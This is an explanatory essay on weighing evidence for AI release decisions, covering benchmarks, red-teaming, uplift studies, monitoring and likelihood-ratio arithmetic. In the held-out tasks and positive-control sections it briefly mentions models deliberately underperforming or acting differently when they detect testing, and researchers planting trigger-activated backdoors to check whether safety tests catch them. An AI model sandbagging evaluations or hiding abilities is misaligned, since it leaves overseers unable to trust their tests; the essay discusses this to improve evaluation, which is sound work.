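# Evidence portfolios for high-stakes AI decisions

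## Five kinds of evidence and what each can show

An evidence portfolio is a set of different kinds of evidence, gathered and weighed together for one stated decision about an AI system, such as whether to release it, limit who can use it, add safeguards, pause work on it or withdraw it. Most portfolios draw on five kinds of evidence: public benchmarks, held-out tasks, red-teaming, uplift studies and deployment monitoring. Each kind measures something different, so a system can pass one kind of test and fail another.

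That happened in an Oxford study of medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint April 2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) describes how Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, help ordinary people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the controls relied on internet search or their own knowledge.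 Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They chose the right course of action in 56.3%, compared with 20% for random guessing. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the course of action but significantly better on the conditions, with odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times those of the participants with an LLM (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

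The transcripts show where information was lost. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario, apparently because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the picture. More was lost after the models made their suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those participants finally wrote down, so participants were only slightly good at picking out the correct suggestions.

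Two cheaper tests would not have predicted this. On 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, the models mostly reached the human pass mark of 60%, but in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among human users. The researchers also ran the experiment with LLMs playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on this measure in each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants.

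The study is a limited guide to present-day chatbots. The team collected its data in autumn 2024, using models that developers have long since replaced, and the participants were acting out illnesses they did not have. The team also added the tests of the models alone after registering its analysis plan. Newer models may do better with real users, but the authors thought it unclear whether higher benchmark scores would carry over. The disagreement between the methods is harder to attribute to the models' age, since all the tests used the same models. The exam scores alone would have given a health service good grounds to deploy the models, while the human trial would have given it good grounds to wait.

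### The decisions and the two ways to get them wrong

Inside a company, a few named people usually decide whether to deploy a system or wait. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large AI developers in the Forum, describes assessment teams that run the tests and separate decision-makers who can stop a deployment or training run and are accountable for the remaining risk. In some fields, a public regulator makes or shares the decision. Once a system is on the market, hospitals, employers and government offices each decide whether to adopt it.

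All of these people can be too cautious or not cautious enough. A developer may release a dangerous system and expose the public to harm, or hold back an acceptable one and deny people its benefits. A list of approved users may let in the wrong person or shut out the doctors and security researchers who would benefit most. Safeguards can be too weak to stop an attacker, or so strict that the system refuses to help a biology student with homework. A pause may end before anyone has fixed the fault, or continue for months afterward. Withdrawing a system too late lets the harm continue, while withdrawing it too soon takes away a tool people had come to rely on.

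The two errors are seldom equally harmful. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that in research on catastrophic misuse, missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and that researchers should design their statistics accordingly. This reverses the usual priority in behavioural science. For a medical chatbot, it is less obvious which error is worse, because people who get no advice from it may get none at all.

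Large developers try to settle part of the decision beforehand by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under some companies' frameworks, a model that reaches the threshold must have a listed set of protections; under others, the company carries out a second assessment of the risk that remains once protections are in place. Writing the threshold down early makes it harder to relax the standard when a finished model is ready for release. Someone must still judge which score on which test counts as "significant help", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that its report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes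 worrying enough to require action.

### Public benchmarks

A public benchmark is a fixed, published set of tasks with a scoring rule that can be used to test any model. It directly measures the share of those tasks that a model gets right under particular settings. Evaluators can usually complete a set of automated benchmarks within days, and they can compare models because everyone uses the same tasks.

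Comparison is also the soundest way to use benchmarks in a safety decision. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "relative capability assessment" for checking whether a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If it does, the new model probably poses no greater risk, and the developer can conclude this without knowing exactly how scores translate into risk. This reasoning is weaker near a capability threshold, where a small gain in score may reflect a real gain in the relevant ability.

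Any broader conclusion depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is used to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One example in the paper is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

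Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the same weakness in benchmark scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order, and should agree less with benchmarks that measure something else. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Labels made little difference among capability benchmarks, where "reasoning" rankings often agreed with "knowledge" rankings as well as rankings within each group agreed with one another. The accuracy score from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so an improvement that they present as fairness may be an improvement in reasoning. The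 analysis is limited because Desai and colleagues assigned many of the labels themselves, and two benchmarks may disagree because each measures a different but legitimate part of a vague idea such as safety. Even then, a decision-maker cannot treat one "safety" score as a substitute for another.

Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. Take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a benchmark of n tasks. They estimate the noise in the gap between the two as

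SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

and then compute R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and a saturation index S = exp(−R²). The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears into the noise. For a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with scores of 95% and 92%, SE is about 0.062, R about 0.48 and S about 0.79, which falls in their "high" band. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 were in that band or above it.

That count should be treated with some caution because the formula divides by √n, where textbook statistics would divide by n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. With n, the benchmark in the example would have an index below 0.001 and count as barely saturated. When the authors checked the effect of switching to n, the order of the benchmarks stayed largely intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The finding that some benchmarks are much more saturated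 than others is therefore more robust than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

Even a fresh and valid benchmark cannot measure a model's causal effect on people, which is the difference between how they fare with access to the model and how they would have fared without it. A benchmark run includes no people and no condition without the model, so it measures neither outcome. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the related point that a model's ability to provide a piece of information does not show how easily a malicious person could have found it elsewhere.

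### Held-out tasks and elicitation

A common worry about published tests is that their answers have entered a model's training data. The worry is practical, since 38.2% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. A held-out task is kept out of publication and training data so that a model cannot have learned its answer. Success on it is therefore clearer evidence that the model can solve unseen problems of that kind. In hazardous fields, secrecy also helps because the questions themselves may be dangerous to publish.

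Held-out tasks suit what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. Specialists name a skill that most would-be attackers lack and need to succeed, such as hands-on laboratory technique, and evaluators test whether the model can supply it, often by comparing its scores with those of human experts. If the model falls well short, it has not removed that obstacle. Concluding that the model is therefore safe enough assumes that the specialists picked the right obstacle. A model that cannot invent a new biological threat may still help with an old one, and an attacker can combine two models that each lack something the other has.

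Secrecy also has drawbacks. Writing good tasks takes experts' time, and outsiders cannot check a hidden test for wrong answers or badly posed questions. Secrecy also does not keep a test useful forever. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they warn test designers against relying on secrecy alone. However, their sample had only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so they could easily have missed a sizeable benefit. Saturation is also a separate problem from leakage, because models can all score near the top of a test whose answers they have never seen. The result is a reason for developers to keep renewing their hidden tasks, but not to publish them.

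A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort is called elicitation, and it involves giving the model suitable prompts, tools, time and computing budget. More effort can reveal more ability, so a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and its true ability may be much higher. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers use versions of their models that refuse less for this testing, since a determined user may get round the refusals in the public version. Developers aim to match what a realistic attacker could achieve, which depends on whether the attacker is a lone amateur or a well-funded group. Results also go out of date even when the model stays the same, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after release. Some developers therefore leave a margin for improvement or set a date for retesting.

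Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also distort the result by changing how the model behaves. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model might underperform on purpose and show its full ability only after release. Evaluators cannot rely on extra prompting to correct for this, so they also cross-check answers between tests and examine the model's reasoning.

### Red-teaming

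In red-teaming, people or programs search for harmful behaviour or failures of safeguards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to nineteenth-century war games in which Prussian officers used blue pieces for their own army and red for the enemy. Unlike someone running a benchmark, a red-teamer reads each answer and changes approach in response.

A successful red-team search proves that a failure is possible. One transcript in which a model gives working instructions for something it should refuse is enough, however well the model does on average elsewhere. The transcript does not show how often the failure happens, because estimating that requires a sample that resembles ordinary use, and red-teamers choose attempts because they are unusual. If a team makes 10,000 attempts and three succeed, the 0.03% success rate reflects the team's skill and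 persistence. The rate may be far lower among ordinary users, and among attackers it could climb towards 100% in a day if somebody posts one of the three prompts online.

A null result, meaning a test that found no harm or no effect, is even weaker evidence. Its value depends on how long the team searched, how skilled its members were and what they were allowed to access. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed scope or criteria for success, that most testing is in English, and that teams focus on the model alone when many failures arise from the surrounding product and its users. Published accounts are often too short for anyone to repeat the tests.

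Showing that a model can produce harmful text also doesn't show that the text would lead to harm. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, red-teaming exercises tend to stop as soon as the model produces forbidden content, and reports rarely include a comparison with what the same person could have done with a search engine. Basing a release decision on a red-team finding therefore requires assuming that real attackers would find the same route, could act on what they got, and could not easily have got it elsewhere. Experts disagree about what red-teaming tests. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum groups it with tests of the model itself, whereas CSET groups it with tests of the model's effect on the world. The Forum's grouping fits the usual practice better, because few exercises examine what happens after the model produces the content. The gap between harmful text and actual harm hardly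 matters for decisions about safeguards, because a demonstrated weakness is reason enough to fix it, and the team can then attack the model again.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. The medical study was an uplift study on a task meant to help people. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except access to the system, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to access. Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence anyone can collect before release of whether a model makes people more capable.

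Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The uplift ratio is U = (people's performance with AI) / (people's performance without AI), where 1 means no change. Testing the AI alone shows whether people add anything or just pass on its answer. Bean and colleagues' medical study included all three, and U was below 1 for naming relevant medical conditions. With each model, people performed less than 40% as well as the model did alone.

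The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the starting success rate, so a decision-maker also needs the success rates with and without help. A rise from 1% to 5% gives U = 5 and a rise from 40% to 80% gives U = 2, though the second adds ten times as many successes per hundred attempts. If nobody succeeds without help, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny.

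The result of an uplift study is specific to the model, task and participants tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single study as information about one configuration, not about the effects of AI in general. The studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) range from no significant uplift in a 2024 exercise with 15 teams to a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy among 57 novices who used several later models in a computer-based study. Because the models, tasks and participants all differed, the gap between these results does not measure progress in the models. CSET also cites research on biological attack planning in which differences in expertise affected the outcome more than access to a language model did.

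For the worst harms, researchers have to use a safe stand-in for the real task, and nobody can check directly how well success at one predicts success at the other. A study may overstate the risk if it provides a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, because this removes obstacles a real attacker would face, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. It may also understate the risk, since paid volunteers may try less hard than someone with a cause. The comparison can also be spoiled if members of the control group secretly use a chatbot or the developer updates the model halfway through.

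Researchers disagree about what such a study should deliver. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to detect any effect that would raise a safety concern. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a trial of its own protocol that formal hypothesis tests make little sense here, because regulators and designers do not currently face a single yes-or-no choice, and that researchers should instead describe how the system changes what people do. That reasoning holds when the aim is to improve a product or write guidance, but it is weaker when a company must decide whether to release a model, because a detailed description without an estimate of the size of the effect does not answer the central question.

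The other difficulty is that a large study can take months, and by its end the developer may have a stronger model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past experiments, and running human trials only as spot checks. The medical study casts doubt on this, because benchmark scores there were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. But it compared only three models, mainly across scenarios, and a formula fitted over many generations of models might do better. Until someone shows that it does, such forecasts are best used to decide which model needs a trial first.

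### Deployment monitoring

Deployment monitoring means collecting usage data, incident reports and outcomes from a system in real use. The users, their motives and the safeguards are real, so it needs no stand-in tasks or volunteers playing a part. Majumdar and colleagues argue that developers cannot do without it because testing before release cannot anticipate everything users and attackers will try.

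Its evidence comes after people have been exposed to the risk. That is tolerable when harm builds up gradually and the developer can reverse course, for instance by limiting use, changing the model or switching it off. Developers can also begin with trusted partners or strict limits on volume and widen access as the record grows. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that this approach mainly helps with risks that escalate continuously, and much less with those that cause sudden, severe harm without warning. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can keep running it whatever the developer does later.

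Monitoring also counts only the misuse it detects. When a filter flags 40 cases, the true number is about 200 if it catches one case in five and about 2,000 if it catches one in fifty. To know which, the developer needs a separate estimate of the catch rate, for example from planting known cases and counting how many the filter finds. Without that estimate, a month with few flags may mean that users behaved well or that the filter missed their misuse. Logs also leave out much of what matters, because a person who takes advice from a chatbot and then goes to hospital, or to a laboratory, usually leaves no further trace in them.

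Usage records also lack a comparison group. If some users of a medical chatbot delay seeing a doctor, we cannot tell from the logs how many would have delayed anyway. Anyone basing a decision on these records therefore has to assume a known catch rate, some idea of what would have happened without the system, and future users who resemble past ones. Common faults can surface within hours or days of release, while rare ones may take months or years. Records from one model can still inform the decision about the next, because they show which tasks people use the earlier model for and which safeguards they get round.

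| Kind of evidence | Question it answers directly | What one must still assume | Usual way of failing | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | What share of these published tasks does the model get right, compared with other models? | The tasks stand for the ability that matters, and the ability affects real outcomes | Poor construct validity, leaked answers, saturation | Low; days |
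| Held-out task | Can the model solve problems of this sort that it has not seen? | The tasks cover the right skills, and testers drew out the model's best performance | Weak elicitation, the wrong bottleneck, errors that outsiders cannot check | Experts' time to write; days to a couple of weeks to run |
| Red-teaming | Does at least one route to harmful behaviour exist? | Real attackers would find the route, could act on the result and lack an easy alternative | A null result from a short or narrow search; no rate | Skilled labour; often days to weeks |
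| Uplift study | How much did this model change what these people achieved on this task? | The result carries over to the real task, other people and newer models | Unrealistic stand-in task, chatbot use among the controls, too few participants | High; often months |
| Deployment monitoring | What events did the developer detect in real use? | Detection works at a known rate, and future use resembles past use | Missed cases, no comparison group, harm before the warning | Continuous cost; hours for common faults, years for rare ones |

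## How far one result should move a decision

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous in some defined way, for example that it helps with a certain crime more often than the company can accept. The odds of danger are then 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A test result changes these odds through its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that result from a dangerous model divided by the probability of getting it from an acceptable one:

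odds of danger after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If 9% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones would pass a test, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.09/0.90 = 0.1. A pass therefore cuts the odds of danger from 1:4 to 1:40, a probability of about 2.4%. The ratio for a fail is 0.91/0.10 = 9.1, which raises the probability to about 69%. If nearly every model passes a test, the ratio for a pass is close to 1, so a pass barely changes the probability of danger, even if the questions look hard.

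### Zero harmful answers and the rule of three

Now suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Its true rate of harmful answers may still be above zero, and the rule of three gives a quick upper bound. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand proposed the rule for medicine in 1983, and Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains to surgeons where it comes from. If every trial carries the same risk p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the risk at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

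(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 520 prompts the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That might be low enough for a developer worried about rude answers, but it would not be for one worried about instructions for a weapon.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. Some surgeons had been recommending a technique based on too few operations to rule out a disastrous rate of injury.

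However, the bound is a poor estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%), and none of the first 167 patients given the new one have had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, twelve times the old risk, though few doctors would have expected the new agent's risk to be close to that. If doctors start with the old agent's risk as their best guess and think it 95% likely that the new risk is below 0.75%, the results from the 167 patients lower the expected risk to 0.022%.

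In their other example, a cautious-looking estimate of a test's error rate leads to a less cautious conclusion. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the best estimate. An AI developer would make the same mistake by assuming a worst-case false-alarm rate for a misuse filter when deciding whether to investigate a flag.

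### What a clean benchmark result is worth

The rule of three puts a limit on one harm rate, but a release decision usually requires comparing the rate expected if the model is dangerous with the rate expected if it is acceptable. Kaur (2026) works out that comparison in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from July. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates are assumptions, since developers have published few measurements.

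Call the two rates p₁ for a dangerous model and p₀ for an acceptable one. The chance of a clean sheet, meaning no harmful answer in n prompts, is (1 − p₁)^n for the dangerous model and (1 − p₀)^n for the acceptable one. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

LR(clean sheet) = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Kaur usually sets p₀ at half of p₁, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. If p₁ is 1 in 100 and p₀ is 1 in 200, a result of no failures on 520 prompts has a ratio of 0.073 and divides the odds of danger by almost 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the dangerous model has a 59% chance of no failures and the acceptable one a 77% chance, so the ratio is 0.77 and the odds fall by only 23%.

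For small rates, the formula is close to e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)). Here n(p₁ − p₀) is the average number of extra harmful answers a dangerous model would give over the test. When that number is far below 1, the ratio is close to 1. To cut the odds tenfold, the test must be long enough for a dangerous model to give about 2.3 extra harmful answers on average, since ln 10 ≈ 2.3. As harm becomes rarer, the number of prompts has to grow in proportion.

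| Harm rate if the model is dangerous | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to test for common kinds of harm but far too few for very rare ones. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for rare harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

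The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumed gap between the models. At a dangerous rate of 1 in 100, the tenfold shift takes 255 prompts if an acceptable model does a tenth as much harm, 458 if it does half as much, and about 2,280 if it does nine-tenths as much. The rates depend on the scoring, because a stricter judge counts more answers as harmful. For any given gap and scoring method, the shift takes about a hundred times as many prompts when harm is a hundred times rarer.

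The test prompts also have to resemble those the model will receive after release. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real first messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the users' messages. This gap is expected because the benchmarks imitate attackers, and Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without one, a test with no harmful responses puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for prompts like the benchmark's, and we can only assume that the limit also holds for attacks on a released model.

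Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more testing. In Kaur's simulations, 520 prompts per model gave a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance required about 3,679 prompts per model. Evaluators can reduce the number of prompts needed by giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this pairing where practical. By the paper's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

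### When one harmful answer outweighs a clean sheet

If exactly one of the n answers is harmful, the ratio becomes

LR(one harm) = (p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^(n − 1)

The factor p₁/p₀ comes from the harmful answer, which Kaur assumes a dangerous model is twice as likely as an acceptable one to give to any one prompt. The rest of the ratio comes from the clean answers. With 520 prompts and harmful-answer rates of 1 in 1,000 for a dangerous model and 1 in 2,000 for an acceptable one, the ratio is 1.54, so one harmful answer raises the odds of danger by about half. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.15, so a single harmful answer is evidence that the model is acceptable, because a dangerous model would give about five on average and an acceptable one two or three.

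A clean sheet and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when

p₁ ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], where r = p₀/p₁

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this crossing point is about 1 in 750. One observed case is stronger evidence than a test that finds none if the harm is rarer than that even in a dangerous model, and weaker evidence if the harm is more common. A larger test lowers the crossing point, to about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts.

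The discussion so far concerns how often a model does harm. A company worried about a recipe that could spread online may care only about whether the model can produce it at all. For that question, one reproduced output is close to decisive. Its ratio is 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive, such as the judge mistaking harmless text for a working recipe. A test that finds no recipe has a ratio near 1 if even a capable model would seldom produce one in response to the prompts. Kaur warns against comparing the strength of these two results, because the first is about ability and the second is about frequency.

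Evaluators may be able to measure rare harms without waiting for them to occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events. Researchers steer the model so that harmful answers become more common, then give each one less weight to correct for the steering. If steering makes a particular answer 100 times as likely, each appearance counts as a hundredth of a case. The paper considers such small probabilities because people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million would mean 100 failures daily. Kaur's limits assume that evaluators simply count harmful answers in independent trials, and Kaur accepts that a more efficient way of drawing out rare harms would change those limits.

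### Related prompts count for less

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, or many questions about one passage. A model that handles one well will probably handle the others well, so each extra prompt adds less information than an unrelated one would. Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error, a measure of the random error in a score, 3.05 times as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones (9,622 / 3.05²). Statisticians call this number the effective sample size.

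For a safety benchmark, Kaur uses the standard approximation

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with ρ = 0.1, they would be worth about 274. At harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean sheet would then cut the odds fourfold, where independent prompts would have cut them nearly fourteenfold. Kaur regards this as a rough method and prefers a model in which each family has its own harm rate. On the same assumptions, that model gives a cut of about sixfold.

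Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. Kaur recounts that Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 described a test of 328 prompts with five answers to each. For four of the prompts, the model gave a response that the scoring judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This suggests that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would produce a response of that kind. Readers cannot calculate what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, although users receive individual answers. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None of the nine reports gave the information on grouping needed to interpret a harm rate.

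### Red-teaming campaigns and positive controls

Kaur counts a whole red-teaming campaign as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because red-teamers adapt each prompt to the last answer. A second trial uses a different person, or a different random seed for an automated attack, and carries nothing over from the first.

Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign gets harmful output from a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 1/9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If a second team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable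 ones, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 2/3, and even five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team.

When a team succeeds, the ratio is q₁/q₀, which is 9 for the discriminating team and 1.06 for the one that breaks nearly everything. Both teams could truthfully report a 90% success rate against dangerous models. A team might have a high q₀ because it counts text that anyone could find with a search engine as a success.

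Developers nevertheless tend to report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, and to compare it between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly. Under Kaur's formula, even a well-measured rate would be insufficient without the corresponding rate for an acceptable model.

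To estimate q₁, a team needs a positive control, which is a model already known to have the ability or flaw in question. If the team's test misses it there, missing it in a new model is little evidence that it is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to mice that medical researchers give a disease in order to test treatments. For example, researchers plant a hidden backdoor that makes the model behave harmfully only when a certain trigger appears, then check whether a safety test detects it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never report how often their tests catch them.

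If a planted flaw is easier to spot than a natural one, the control makes q₁ look too high and the null result too reassuring. The same happens if the new model can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves differently when tested, but the control cannot. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which is about models built for research into their internal workings, requires that such a model reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and not reveal the flaw through its ordinary outputs or internal activity. Four earlier projects in the paper's comparison reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

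Controls also need to be repeated. If a team finds the planted flaw in all five of its trials, its miss rate could still be as high as 45%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. With q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign against the new model would then have a ratio of about 0.5. If the team instead starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely, its best estimate after five successes is 1 in 7, and the ratio is 0.16. Winkler and colleagues' argument supports using the best estimate here, but the gap between 0.5 and 0.16 shows that five trials establish little.

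Estimating q₀ requires the opposite kind of control, a model already known to be acceptable. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, says a negative control must go through the whole procedure, including any selection of results. A red team would therefore attack the acceptable model with the same effort and have the same judges pick out the worst transcripts. When nobody can measure q₀, Kaur recommends using an upper bound, which understates the value of a failed campaign.

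### Null results in uplift studies

Kaur leaves human trials to later work, but two numbers that researchers choose when they plan an uplift study are enough to give a likelihood ratio. Power is the probability of a statistically significant result if the model gives people a dangerous amount of help, with that amount stated in advance. Alpha is the probability of a significant result if the model gives no help at all, usually 5%. For a null result,

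LR(null result) = (1 − power) / (1 − alpha)

With 50% power, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, so it roughly halves the odds of danger. With 90% power, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, so a null result divides the odds by 9.5. A significant result multiplies the odds by power/alpha, which is 10 at 50% power and 18 at 90%. A small study can therefore be strong evidence of danger if it finds an effect, even though a null result from it would be weak evidence of safety.

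Higher power requires many more participants. Suppose 10% of people complete a task unaided, and a developer would regard 20% with the model's help as dangerous. A one-sided test needs about 70 people in each group for 50% power to detect that increase, and about 215 for 90%. Power also depends on the size of the effect. If the developer decides that a rise to 15% would be dangerous, the study with 215 people per group has just under 50% power to detect it, and a null result again only about halves the odds of a rise that large.

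The label "not significant" also leaves out information. In a study with 90% power, an estimated effect of exactly zero would cut the odds of danger about seventyfold, by the usual normal approximation. An estimate that just missed significance would raise them by about 70%, because it would be closer to the dangerous effect than to zero. Both would count as null results, but readers can tell them apart if researchers publish the estimate and its standard error.

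Adding participants cannot make up for a badly chosen task. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the study would miss a dangerous model because the safe stand-in task leaves out the skill that matters. If the study otherwise has 90% power, this raises the likelihood ratio for a null result from 0.11 to 0.28, and no number of participants can bring it below 0.2. The same limit applies to a red team's null result if there is a one in five chance that the model hides its ability during testing.

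### Silence from monitoring

A month without incidents counts in a system's favour only to the extent that a dangerous system would have produced incidents and the developer would have detected them. Suppose a dangerous system would cause λ harmful events on average in the period, independently of one another, and the developer detects each with probability d. If an acceptable system would cause none, the ratio for a month of silence is

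LR(silence) = e^(−λd)

If five events are expected and the filter catches one in five, the ratio is 0.37. If the filter catches only one in fifty, the ratio is 0.90, and a month with no detections provides almost no evidence.

Better detection cannot help when the expected number of events is tiny. If a dangerous system would lead to one catastrophe in twenty years, λ for the first year is 0.05, and seeing no catastrophe that year has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 even with perfect detection. The same limit determines how many miles a driverless car must be driven to show that it is safe. Delayed discovery also lowers λ, because misuse that takes six months to come to light isn't counted in the first month.

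### The loss ratio and the release rule

How low the odds must go depends on the cost of each mistake. The loss ratio L is the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous system divided by the cost of wrongly holding back an acceptable one. If a needless delay costs 1 unit, releasing has an expected cost of L times the probability that the system is dangerous. Waiting has an expected cost of 1 times the probability that it is acceptable. Releasing is the cheaper choice only when

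odds of danger < 1/L

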